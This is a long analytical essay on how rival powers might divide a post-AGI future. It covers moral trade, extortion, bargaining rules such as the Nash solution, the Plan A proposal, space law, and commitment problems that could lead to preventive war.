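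A could offer B half of its galaxies, or 5% of the total, in return for a ban. The transfer alone would lower A's score by 0.05 points and raise B's by 0.45. Including the effects of the ban, A would gain 2.95 points and B would gain 0.25. B would accept as little as 2.3% of the galaxies, and A would be willing to give up all of its 10%.

Tomasik compares this kind of suffering to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that, when bargaining is easy, a polluter and its victims can reach the outcome that is worth most to them together, whoever has the legal right. If the treaty gave B no right to use the painful method, B would need A's permission, which is worth only 0.2 points to B, far too little to compensate A. The robots are spared under either rule, but A has to compensate B only if B starts with the right. Each side therefore has a reason to fight over the starting rules, and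 some practices might belong under universal prohibitions that nobody has to bargain for.

Voters might dislike the idea of such payments. Pelc ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, asking about deals between opponents over party politics and abortion. Large majorities were open to the deals, but people with stronger views were less willing, and telling respondents that legislators trade votes reduced support. Pelc suspects that disapproval of such deals in politics affected the answers. The study is an early draft about private citizens, so it is only weak evidence of how the public would react to its leaders making such a bargain.

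Tomasik notes that offering people money to violate a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may concede one sacred value in exchange for another. If governments behave the same way, A would do better to offer B a ban on something B hates than to offer it a few hundred million galaxies.

### Trust and what would have happened anyway

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. One part of this is factual trust, or confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. A customer can look at the apples before paying, but Victoria can't watch all of Paul's meals, and inspecting conduct in distant star systems would be harder still. Ord suggests that the parties check on each other and end the deal if they find cheating, or put money in escrow that a cheater would forfeit. Regular checks help because a cheater would lose the benefits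 of later cooperation, but they work only while the other side can still withhold something that matters.

The other part is counterfactual trust, or confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. Victoria has to believe that Paul wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. No inspector can establish this, and Paul may not know himself. Ord thinks that contract law can't help and that long agreements make the problem worse, because nobody can predict what someone would have chosen many years later. The problem is smallest between friends and over periods of about a year, so it would be especially large in a permanent agreement between rival powers.

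A small concession can be worthwhile even when the side making it doubts the other side's claims. In the robot example, A gives up 0.05 points to prevent a loss of 3, which is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than about a 1.7% chance that B would otherwise use the method. If A had to give up 2 points, it would have to be at least two thirds sure. Pelc adds that both sides have an incentive to misrepresent their beliefs, and B would naturally claim to be very attached to its painful method.

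A party's moral theory also affects how far others can trust it. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a party should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and its reputation was safe. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself is a safer partner. In Pelc's survey, people who reasoned in a consequentialist way were more open to moral trade, so the parties most willing to trade may also be the hardest to trust.

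### Trade as a route to a very good future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill give moral trade a much larger role. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Humanity could reach one if most people with power came to hold the correct moral view and acted on it, but they think this is unlikely. They find it more plausible that a minority will do so, perhaps as few as one person in a million, weighted by power, and will get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else. They call this the most likely route to a very good future.

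A small minority can get so much because other people's wishes may take few resources to satisfy. Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant and recognisable society throughout the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the roughly 20 billion other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Similarly, if most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital minds and could improve it cheaply, a minority that cared about it could pay them to do so.

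Some groups can satisfy their different values with the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might create beings who have both. Tomasik imagines staples designed with room for paperclips inside, so that a staple maker could satisfy a paperclip maker with material it was already using.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to work badly between groups with linear values, because each wants to use every resource in its own way and no shared use would satisfy both. They also warn that groups with similar views may trade less successfully than groups with very different ones. Two groups that value worship but follow different gods have no act of worship they can share, but either could make a deal with people who care mainly about the environment. Two governments that both value national greatness might have the same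 difficulty trading with each other.

The timing of a deal matters because people who are already rich may have satisfied their modest wishes and have only unlimited ones left. A deal made before they become rich could give them most of what they want using few resources, while a later deal would have to satisfy the wishes that remain.

Trade can achieve this only if the groups have institutions that let them trade and a majority can't ban what a minority values most. Power must also be spread widely enough that someone with good values has some. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to help by finding bargains that humans would miss and by making contracts that nobody can break. Such contracts would largely solve Ord's problem of factual trust, but neither side would learn from them what the other would have done without a deal.

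Dividing the future between two governments would spread power only slightly more widely than giving it all to one, but Forethought's paper on early agreements argues that even two systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. A commenter in the forum thread *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) replies that two systems might also bring war, threats and wasteful competition, and would rather the United States and China built a single superintelligence together. MacAskill is only moderately hopeful, guessing in his summary for Forethought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10% of what it could be.

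### Threats

If one side will pay to stop a practice, the other has a reason to start it. Ord's example is a man who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat hoping that somebody will pay him to stop. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a worse case, in which someone threatens to mistreat animals purely to extract resources from a person who cares about them.

In the robot example, B might instead have no use for the painful method and lose 0.1 points by adopting it. B could still threaten to adopt it unless A hands over all its galaxies and a fifth of Earth and the nearby worlds. A would lose 1.9 points by giving in and 3 by refusing, so it would give in, and B would gain 1.1. If B could threaten something that would make A lose 5 points, it could demand nearly that much and leave A with little more than 4.1, which is less than the 5 it could expect from an even race. A government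 that foresaw this might refuse to agree to the division.

The post *extortion and trade negotiations* compares such demands with the default, which is what would have happened without a threat. In extortion, the extorter does best if the victim gives in, which leaves the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat would leave both worse off than the default. B's demand fits this description. A negotiator who threatens to walk away is only threatening to return to the default, so hard bargaining is not extortion.

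In the earlier version of the story, B actually wanted the method and A paid it to stop. A treaty clause and a team of inspectors could look the same in both cases. The only difference is what B would have done otherwise, which Ord thinks is the hardest thing to establish. Being unable to tell the two cases apart therefore does more damage than an occasional wasted payment.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining over gains from trade, because once someone has made a threat, both sides would rather the victim give in than see the threat carried out. A victim considering only the current threat will therefore give in. But a power with a reputation for giving in to extorters will attract more threats, whereas a reputation for compensating others for real concessions attracts more offers.

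If a victim refuses, the extorter may carry out the threat, which may be worse than losing the resources. Suppose groups spend 1% of all resources on things that others hate. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses about two percentage points of its possible value. If they count a hundred times as much, the whole future is worth slightly less than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think the prospects for trade depend on which moral view is correct, as the table shows. Views on which value has a ceiling can be nearly satisfied with limited resources, while on other views more resources are always better.

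| If the correct moral view says that | Very good future through trade if some threats are carried out | Very good future through trade if threats are prevented |
|---|---|---|
| value has a ceiling, and bad things don't count much more than good ones | likely | likely |
| value has a ceiling, and bad things count far more | unlikely | likely |
| value has a ceiling, and good things can't make up for bad ones | unlikely | likely |
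| value has no ceiling | doubtful, and unlikely if bad things count far more | unlikely, unless other groups can share the same resources |

Ord's reply to the problem of bad incentives is that people would stop offering to pay if they thought their offers did more harm than good. This reply works against the opportunistic meat-eater, who depends on others being willing to make offers. It's much weaker against an extorter, who only needs a victim that would rather pay than suffer.

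A could also announce that it will never give in to threats. If B believed this, it would have no reason to make its demand, since carrying out the threat would lose it 0.1 points for no gain. But A has to convince B that it would refuse even when giving in would lose it fewer points. B may also have committed itself to carrying out its threats, and if both keep their commitments, the robots suffer and both powers lose. Britain and the United States have a policy of not paying ransoms to terrorist groups, but these groups have continued to seize their citizens.

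Refusing all such payments would also rule out honest trades. A could instead agree to pay B to give up only practices that B already had when they signed the treaty. Schemes that pay countries to preserve forests often do something similar by comparing deforestation with past rates. But most of the practices at issue in a division of the future don't exist yet, so the two powers would have to list at the start what each expects to want and agree on a price for giving it up. B could still exaggerate its wishes, but only during that negotiation, when A could still walk away.

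The agreement could also ban threats. If two powers each hate something the other could do, both have a reason to accept such a ban, but a power that hates very little would give up leverage and get little protection in return. A general ban on threats would also be hard to enforce, because judges would have to decide why a power had adopted a practice. Banning specific practices whatever the motive would be easier, although no list would cover everything a superintelligent extorter could think of.

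Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats while being both stable and acceptable to everyone. They admit that they haven't looked into the problem closely, and that little has been written about it publicly, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. These replies are therefore partial answers at most. The best is probably a list of banned practices agreed before anyone has a decisive advantage, though its value depends on whether someone can enforce it.

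A power that cared only about its own territory couldn't be extorted this way, because it wouldn't care how B treated its own robots. It would also have no reason to offer B anything to treat them better. Powers that couldn't agree on a ban could still swap Earth for distant galaxies, because that trade only requires each power to want different places for itself.

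## What would be divided and how the shares would be set

Two powers could divide the future by territory, with one taking Earth and the other taking distant galaxies. They could instead divide things that already exist, such as computing power, or things with no location, such as votes in a joint AI project or the goals of a single AI that works for both. Some of these shares are much easier to measure than others, and some require far more cooperation afterwards. The powers would also need a rule for how much each gets, and the obvious rules lead to very different splits.

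### Territory and sunlight

The simplest border is a plane through the Sun, with each power taking everything on its own side. Galaxies fill space almost evenly at very large scales, so each side would hold close to half of the roughly 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe. The Sun lies about 26,000 light-years from the centre of the Milky Way, so a plane through the Sun could divide our own galaxy unevenly, but one that also passes through the centre would cut it into fairly equal halves.

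If the two powers disagree about what counts as half, one can place the dividing plane and the other can pick a side, as children do when they split a cake. The first has an incentive to make the sides equally good by its own standards, and the second takes the side it prefers, so each gets at least half by its own standards. This simple version produces only equal shares.

A quota would be a more practical way to divide the Sun's energy than a border, with each power allowed to collect a stated number of watts. Each could roughly check the other's use with telescopes, because machines eventually give off as heat nearly all the energy they use. Dividing space with a plane wouldn't work, because solar collectors would cross the border twice on every orbit of the Sun. If the powers took different distances from the Sun, the inner collectors would shade the outer ones.

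The solar system holds a tiny share of the resources to be divided, but it matters most for the balance of power because the rival powers would reach it first. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought warns that a state could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by seizing unowned resources there. A treaty that divided the galaxies but left the asteroids to whoever reached them first would therefore give the other powers very little protection.

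Some dangers would also cross any border. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the speculative example of false vacuum decay, a physical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If one power set it off, the other would lose its half too, so even powers that wanted nothing to do with each other would need a few common rules.

### Computing power, votes and profits

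Computing power is easier to count because it sits in data centres today. A finished AI model costs almost nothing to copy, so two governments can both have it, but they can't both run it on the same chips at the same time. Under a proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the United States and China would develop advanced AI in a joint laboratory, and each would get roughly equal computing power to run the models. Both would then have equally good models and could use about the same number of AI workers.

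Countries with equal computing power could still differ in strength, because AI workers need machines to act through. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, limits robots as well as chips, and caps the United States at 80 million robots in 2032. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a largely favourable review, predicts that the robot limits will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Limits proportional to population would shrink China's present lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on present numbers. The two countries would also argue about what counts as a robot.

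Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the powers would have to renew any division of computing power every few years. Such a division would work more like an arms limit than a lasting settlement, but it could keep the two sides evenly matched while they negotiated one.

Two partners in a joint project can split the profits in any ratio, but votes are harder to divide. Under majority voting, a partner with 51% of the votes decides everything. If each has 50%, either can block the other, and a deadlock over a dangerous system could be as bad as a wrong decision. Weighted votes work better in a body with many members, such as the satellite organisation Intelsat, where no single state needs a majority. A share of profits without votes is a weak guarantee, since the controlling partner could decide what counts as profit.

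### One AI with two masters

The powers could also build one AI to pursue both sets of goals, each with a weight of one half. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that such fixed weights make sense if the parties agree about how likely each outcome is. In that case, every efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their satisfaction, and the weights never change. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

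Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that this fails when the parties start with different beliefs. An efficient AI then gives more weight over time to the party whose predictions prove right. At every step it chooses the action that maximizes

w<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>

Here w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability, under the party's original beliefs, of everything the AI has since observed, and E is how much satisfaction the party now expects from the action. A party that thought what happened was unlikely has a small P, so its wishes count for less.

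Suppose the two governments start with equal weights of 0.5. The Americans think there is an 80% chance that fusion power will be cheap by 2045, and the Chinese think there is a 40% chance. If it is cheap, the products of weight and probability are 0.4 and 0.2, so American wishes count twice as much from then on. If it isn't, the products are 0.1 and 0.3, and Chinese wishes count three times as much.

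This amounts to a bet on fusion. If both sides have logarithmic values, the AI divides resources in proportion to the current weights, so the Americans get two thirds if fusion is cheap and a quarter if it isn't. The Americans estimate that this is as good as a guaranteed 55% of resources, and China estimates that its side of the bet is as good as a guaranteed 54%. Both prefer the bet to a fixed half because each thinks the other is wrong about fusion.

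If two parties started with equal weights and one gave what happened twice the probability that the other gave it in each of ten forecasts, the weights would be about a thousand to one. One party could end up with almost all the influence without anybody breaking the agreement. With linear values, a single surprise could leave one party with nothing, because the AI would give everything to whichever party had the larger weight.

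The losing government would probably try to switch the AI off, whatever it had agreed to. Each side would also have a reason to misstate its beliefs. In the fusion example, if China reports its 40% honestly, the Americans do best by claiming 69%. Two governments might sensibly choose fixed weights and accept the small loss of efficiency. They could also share their evidence beforehand, since Harsanyi's result applies once they agree about the odds.

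Under *AI 2040: Plan A*, different AIs would serve different parties. *Introducing Plan A* says each country would either give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs would bargain with one another to settle any conflicts. If the bargaining went badly, each power would still have its own agent.

### What space law forbids

A treaty splitting outer space in half between the United States and China would contradict the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which both have joined. Article II bars any state from appropriating outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or "by any other means". Article I makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", a principle that exists to serve collective and future interests, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026). Any party can leave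 the treaty a year after giving notice, so the obstacle is more political than legal. More than a hundred other states belong to the treaty, and they would see two members claiming territory that no state is allowed to own.

The treaty has no rule about who owns resources once somebody has removed them. Some lawyers compare extracting them to fishing on the high seas, which nobody owns, though a crew owns its catch. The United States adopted that position in a 2015 law that lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, while disclaiming sovereignty over the bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States and partner countries published in 2020, likewise hold that extraction is not in itself appropriation. China has not signed them.

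This reading is fairly new. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* points out that until recently lawyers took the treaty to forbid all appropriation, including private ownership of resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further by making the Moon a common heritage, which gave poorer countries a basis to claim a share of what richer ones extract there. Neither the United States nor China has joined it.

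Energy quotas would fit the Outer Space Treaty better than a border would, because neither power would claim to own the Sun. But the comparison with fishing weakens as the amount of energy taken grows. A state that took a star's whole output would in practice have appropriated the star by use, which Article II forbids.

The two governments have not settled far smaller questions either. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) found that existing agreements do little to resolve conflicts on the Moon between scientific research and mining, particularly mining for water ice in a few dark craters near the poles. The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) concludes that activity in space is outpacing the rules that govern it, and that cooperation has declined since the first space race.

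### Equal shares, head counts and present strength

Without an agreement, resources would go to whoever reached them first. Forethought thinks this could waste much of the resources at stake. Each side would have a reason to burn the resources it had already reached in order to send out more and faster probes, and the sides most willing to do so would end up with the most territory.

An equal split needs no explanation. Neither power owns any galaxies today, so splitting them equally would not take away an existing lead, as splitting robots equally would. But the two governments may not both accept being equals. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the view that China might accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that enshrined American superiority, while Washington would insist on staying ahead. If so, he thinks, there is probably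 no deal that both would sign, unless America got much else in return or the situation became desperate. He adds that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before they were made, and that he would happily give away half of the future himself.

Shares by population are also easy to defend, but they give very different results. Between the two countries alone, the United States would get about 20% and China 80%. If every country took part, the American share would be about 4% and the Chinese about 17%.

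A split by present strength needs a measure of strength. International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025 put the US share of combined US and Chinese output at about 61% at market exchange rates, but about 43% after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The United States would prefer to count advanced chips, and China robots and factories.

An auction helps to decide who gets which galaxies, but the bidders must first decide how much each can spend. If they bid with money, it has to go to somebody, and whoever receives it is in effect the original owner. If everyone on Earth shared the proceeds equally, the result would be much the same as giving each person an equal claim and letting people trade. Alternatively, each power could get the same number of tokens, worthless for anything else, and bid with those. No power would then end up preferring what another bought, because it could have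 bought the same thing.

### The Nash solution

Bargaining theorists start from what each party would get without a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable settlement:

- No other settlement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Two parties in identical positions get the same.
- The result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's satisfaction.
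- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway changes nothing.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four of his conditions. It selects the settlement with the largest product of the two parties' gains, each measured from that party's disagreement point.

In Moorhouse's example, the parties divide 10,000 units and score outcomes on a logarithmic scale. If the Americans have a 90% chance of winning the race, their expected score from racing is 3.6 and China's is 0.4, so a deal has to beat those scores. With 5,000 units each, both score about 3.70. The American gain is 0.10 and the Chinese gain is 3.30, which gives a product of 0.33. With 8,850 units for the Americans and 1,150 for China, the gains are 0.35 and 2.66, and the product is 0.92, the highest of any split.

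The leader does so well because the rule compares proportional changes in each side's gain. Starting from an equal split, moving 1,000 units from China to the Americans raises the American gain by 80% and lowers the Chinese gain by only 3%. China expects so little from the race that almost any deal is a great improvement for it, so the rule gives it a smaller share.

The table compares the rules at these odds, where the race's guaranteed equivalent is 3,981 units for the Americans and about 2.5 for China.

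| Rule | United States | China | Both prefer it to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | yes |
| Population of the two countries | about 2,000 | about 8,000 | no |
| Size of the economy at market exchange rates | about 6,100 | about 3,900 | yes |
| Equal shares of the units gained by not racing | about 7,000 | about 3,000 | yes |
| Nash solution | about 8,850 | about 1,150 | yes |

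If each side values its share linearly and the race carries a 10% chance of ruin, the same odds make racing worth 81% of the future to the Americans and 9% to China. The Nash solution splits the remaining 10% equally, so the Americans get 86% and China gets 14%.

These figures use the race as the disagreement point, meaning what each side would get without a deal. That can be wrong even when the race is a real possibility. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), argued that the right disagreement point depends on what pushes the parties to settle. If the race continues during the talks and could end them at any moment, it is the right disagreement point and the Americans get 8,850 units.

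Suppose instead that both sides pause while they negotiate, each keeping the 10 units it holds today. Their positions are then identical, except that the Americans can threaten to resume the race. The race is worth less to them than a guaranteed half, so China has no reason to believe the threat. Pausing before the talks could therefore leave the leader with 3,850 fewer units, more than a third of the total. This gives a leading power a strong reason to want the shares settled before any pause, while the weaker power has reason to want the pause first.

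### Why rewarding power encourages jockeying

Under the Nash solution, a side with a 50% chance of winning gets 5,000 units. At 60% it gets about 5,940, at 70% about 6,890, and at 80% about 7,850. Each extra percentage point adds nearly 1% of the whole future to its share, or about 190 million galaxies. Two governments that expected to use this rule would each have a strong reason to improve their odds before signing.

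Both sides could easily end up worse off. Suppose each side's share equals its odds of winning, and each can raise its odds by ten points by cutting corners, but each side that does so adds three points to the chance of ruin for both. If neither cuts corners, each expects 50% of the future. If only one does, it expects 58.2% and the other 38.8%. If both do, their odds are still even and each expects 47%. Each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both do it and expect 47% instead of 50%.

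The AI Futures Project points out in its supplement on space that people who expect to share the future according to bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion trying to strengthen their positions instead of reducing the risks. A fixed equal split removes this incentive, because a stronger side gets no more than a weaker one.

Other rules have similar weaknesses. Setting shares by population would reward countries for adding people, who might one day include copies of digital minds. The powers could prevent this by using figures from a past year, which nobody can change. Countries would then lobby over which year to use, but that is much less dangerous than an AI race.

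If values are logarithmic, the leader would accept an equal split only until its chance of winning reaches about 92%, so a weaker side that wants half has to get the deal signed before then.

### How Plan A would divide space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors see a 5 to 20% chance that something like it will happen. Its epilogue and space governance supplement describe a division among people as well as states, in which everyone receives a claim on space resources that they can later sell. The writer UmamiCuboid, commenting on the epilogue, calls these claims "tickets" and estimates that each person's would cover about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies.

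The plan uses auctions to allocate galaxies. The world's private wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so if buyers offered all of it for all the galaxies, each galaxy would cost about $25,000. Any real price would be far lower. If the galaxies together sold for less than 1% of the world's wealth, or under $250 each, a government a thousand years later might well call the sale unfair and cancel it.

The supplement also suggests releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on, so that later generations could correct mistakes in the first rounds. Only three or four galaxies are lost each year, so the early delays would lose a very small share of the total. If the intervals kept growing tenfold, about 2% of the galaxies would be gone by the eighth stage, after a hundred million years, and most would be gone by the tenth, after ten billion years.

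Staged release suits a single society better than two rivals. If 90% of the future is still undivided after the first of ten stages, a power that pulls ahead has nine more chances to take everything. Drexler's argument for sharing also depends on leaders dividing the whole expansion at once. The two powers could avoid both problems by fixing their shares of every stage now and leaving for later only how each distributes its own part.

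Another 10% would go to people who behaved altruistically during the transition, to give them a reason to reduce risks instead of gathering wealth and influence. But this requires a measure of altruism, and people would quickly learn to do whatever raised their score. Two governments would also find it hard to agree on whose conduct had been altruistic.

Rules against slavery and torture would apply in every galaxy, whoever owned it. According to the supplement, it may take advanced AI to work out exactly what these rules cover, partly because nobody knows which experiences are bad for a digital mind. The supplement also suggests that probes carry an AI guard to stop colonists from seizing other people's property.

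### The dispute over tradable claims

Critics of the epilogue object that if people can sell their claims, the inequality of the 2030s will become permanent. Wealthy people could buy claims from poorer ones, and the epilogue concedes that the wealthy would end up controlling much of space. The critics think this would matter even if everyone were rich by today's standards. Someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much energy as someone with one. If energy limits how long a mind can keep running, the extra energy would mean a longer life rather than more luxuries.

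Critics point to Russia, which gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small number of owners controlled much of the economy. The critics also expect harm long before anyone reaches a galaxy. If people believe that their wealth when superintelligence arrives will fix their position for good, they will take reckless risks to get rich in time and oppose any safety measure that delays them.

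One proposed remedy is to ban sales, as most countries do with organs. Alternatively, the first round could cover only the space within 1,000 light-years, and later contests or votes could settle each further shell.

Defenders of tradable claims can reply that a ban on sales would block exchanges that both sides want. Someone who would rather have a comfortable life on Earth than own two galaxies would have to keep the galaxies. The ban would also rule out moral trades over territory. The supplement considers a waiting period before people can sell, and describes even that as somewhat paternalistic.

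UmamiCuboid doubts that most people would sell their shares. Giving everyone a share of the universe creates an enormous amount of new property, and there may not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small part of it. Even so, if buyers offered 1% of the world's wealth for all the claims, each person would get about $600. Few Americans would accept that, but many of the world's poorest people would. Russians sold their vouchers under similar pressure.

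Plan A handles this problem better, but only if the rest of the plan works. By 2035 its governments pay every citizen a dividend worth $1.6 million a year. People with that income wouldn't need to sell their claims to galaxies to cover living expenses, and a waiting period would give them time to learn what the claims were worth. The critics' other complaint, that people would scramble for wealth beforehand, is harder to answer. The promise of a generous dividend might calm people who fear poverty, but it would do little to calm those who want to own more than everyone else.

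UmamiCuboid also objects to the shares people would keep, since many would go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, another commenter replied that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other ways of settling religious conflict, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change their views within a few thousand years. A third pointed out that believers could tell their AIs to keep them faithful forever. This part of the dispute is about how free the owners should be, and it would arise under any rule that gave ordinary people a share.

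The post *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it shows a lack of imagination to expect company shares to be exchangeable for moons and galaxies after superintelligence arrives. A reply accepts that property rights might not survive but defends planning for the possibility that they will. Companies train AI systems to follow a written specification, and systems that kept doing so would have no particular reason to redistribute all wealth.

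Tradable claims would also complicate a division between the two powers. Equal claims per person would favour China, but a market in those claims would favour the United States, whose households hold about a third of the world's private wealth. Washington might accept equal claims if it could rely on Americans being able to buy more of them. Beijing would then have a reason to forbid its citizens to sell to foreigners.

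## Why a side with a decisive advantage may break its promise

Any rule for setting shares works only if both sides keep to them. But a government with a decisive strategic advantage could seize its rival's share at little risk, and a rival that expects this has reason to attack first. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides want a deal, but one will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now.

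### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

Both sides lose something in a war, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments might fail to reach one. They may misjudge the odds of winning because each hides its strength or resolve from the other to get better terms. Or they may agree about the odds but be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement.

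Fearon illustrates the second case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Both would gain from a deal to leave each other alone, but with no sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on it. People who expect to deal with each other again often have a reason to keep their promises, because they would lose future cooperation by cheating. This doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is shot can't punish the other. Similarly, a state couldn't punish a rival that used a decisive strategic advantage to break its promise.

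Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of conflict, including civil wars and coups, to the same four premises:

- The parties are dividing a flow of benefits, and nobody can hold them to a future division of it.
- Each party can use force to secure some expected share of the flow.
- Using force destroys part of the flow.
- The share that each party could secure by force changes over time.

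A party that is weak now and will soon be strong has to buy off its rival in the meantime. It can hand over everything it has today, but its promises about later years are credible only up to the point where it would rather fight than pay. Let B be the total value of the flow, M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> what the rising and declining sides could each secure by force now, M<sub>1</sub>′ what the rising side could secure next year, and w the weight that both give to next year compared with this one. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down if

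wM<sub>1</sub>′ − M<sub>1</sub> > B − (M<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>2</sub>)

War follows when the shift in power over a year is larger than what the two governments save by not fighting, even if both know all the facts and neither is especially greedy.

### The declining side's choice

Suppose two governments are dividing benefits worth 1 unit a year. If the declining side fights now, it has an even chance of winning all the benefits permanently, but it loses a tenth of their total value in the war. From next year, it will have almost no chance of winning.

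Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of the total. The most that the rising side can reliably offer is the whole of this year's benefits, or 1 unit. It can promise more for later years, but by then it will have no reason to pay. If each year counts w times as much as the year before, the whole flow is worth 1/(1 − w), and the declining side fights if

0.4/(1 − w) > 1

which holds when w is above 0.6. Few governments care so little about next year that they would fall below this. At a weight of 0.95, the flow is worth 20 units, so fighting is worth 8 and peace is worth 1.

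A permanent equal split would be worth 10 units to each side, and both would prefer it to war. The rising side could agree to it in good faith this year and still want to break it next year. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion.

Powell's version of the model gives nearly the same threshold, about 0.61. In his version, the declining side makes the offers and can keep a tenth of the flow in later years, because a rival that is sure to win would still destroy that much by fighting.

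A slower decline would leave room for a deal. If the declining side's chances fell steadily over ten years, and the rising side gave it the entire flow during that time, those years would be worth 40% of the total, with each year weighted at 0.95 of the one before. That is just enough to keep the peace, but no government would gladly make such a large concession. An intelligence explosion that changed the balance within a year or two would rule out even this deal.

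Fearon sees a similar problem before the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, and Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But a stronger Russia could have pressed its claims there whatever it had promised, and Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

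The example assumes linear values. A side with logarithmic values would value an even chance of winning the 10,000 units no more than a guaranteed 100, so it wouldn't attack if it expected a dominant rival to leave it 500. A government's decision to attack may therefore depend more on how it expects a winner to behave than on its exact odds of winning, which is why winner-take-all talk from the likely winner is dangerous.

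### Sabotage, first strikes and shared chips

Against an AI programme, "fighting" could mean bombing data centres, corrupting a training run, cutting the power supply, stealing or damaging chips, or killing researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any state's bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage, and hope that this prospect will deter such bids.

Sabotage destroys much less than war, which makes an attack more likely in Powell's model. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, and fighting destroys a fraction d of what they are dividing, a lasting shift of more than d/(1 − d) in the chance of winning leads to a fight. That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10%, but only about one point if sabotage destroys 1%. But sabotage achieves less than war, because the victim can rebuild. The saboteur may then have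 to strike again and risk starting the war it was trying to avoid.

An advantage to striking first would shrink the range of workable deals further. Suppose war destroys a tenth of the total, and a side wins 55% of the time if it attacks first and 45% if the other side does. Only splits that give each side between 49.5% and 50.5% would then keep both from attacking. At 60% and 40%, no split would. Fearon thinks that first strikes have rarely mattered this much in practice, and that in 1914 they became a worry only late in the crisis. Cyberattacks may be different, because an attacker with a way into a rival's systems may lose it as soon as the rival repairs the flaw.

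Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for defending Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the improved position to demand more. On Fearon's account, both sides would have preferred to avoid the Winter War that resulted. Unlike a division of distant galaxies, a division of AI chips has the same weakness, since a power that receives chips can use them to catch up or pull ahead.

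Powell adds that a series of small concessions needn't cause a war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger is a sudden, large shift in power. Handing over chips in batches might be safe until one more batch lets the rival automate its AI research, and neither government knows how many chips that would take.

### Recent work on preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, leads to preventive war. Burdette and Demelash consider such a war unlikely, but find that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

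Fearon's model suggests a reason for this second finding, even though the trailing state seems to have more to fear. A state that alone has AGI is very strong for now, but it is also the declining side if its rivals are catching up. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning a war today and will have a 50% chance next year, and that fighting today is worth 0.8 of the total benefits after costs. Even if it could have all of this year's benefits and be certain of half from then on, it would do better to fight if it valued next year's benefits at more than 0.4 of this year's. The threshold for the trailing side above was 0.6. So a leader might break a promise to share because it fears losing its advantage, even if it never wanted to dominate anyone.

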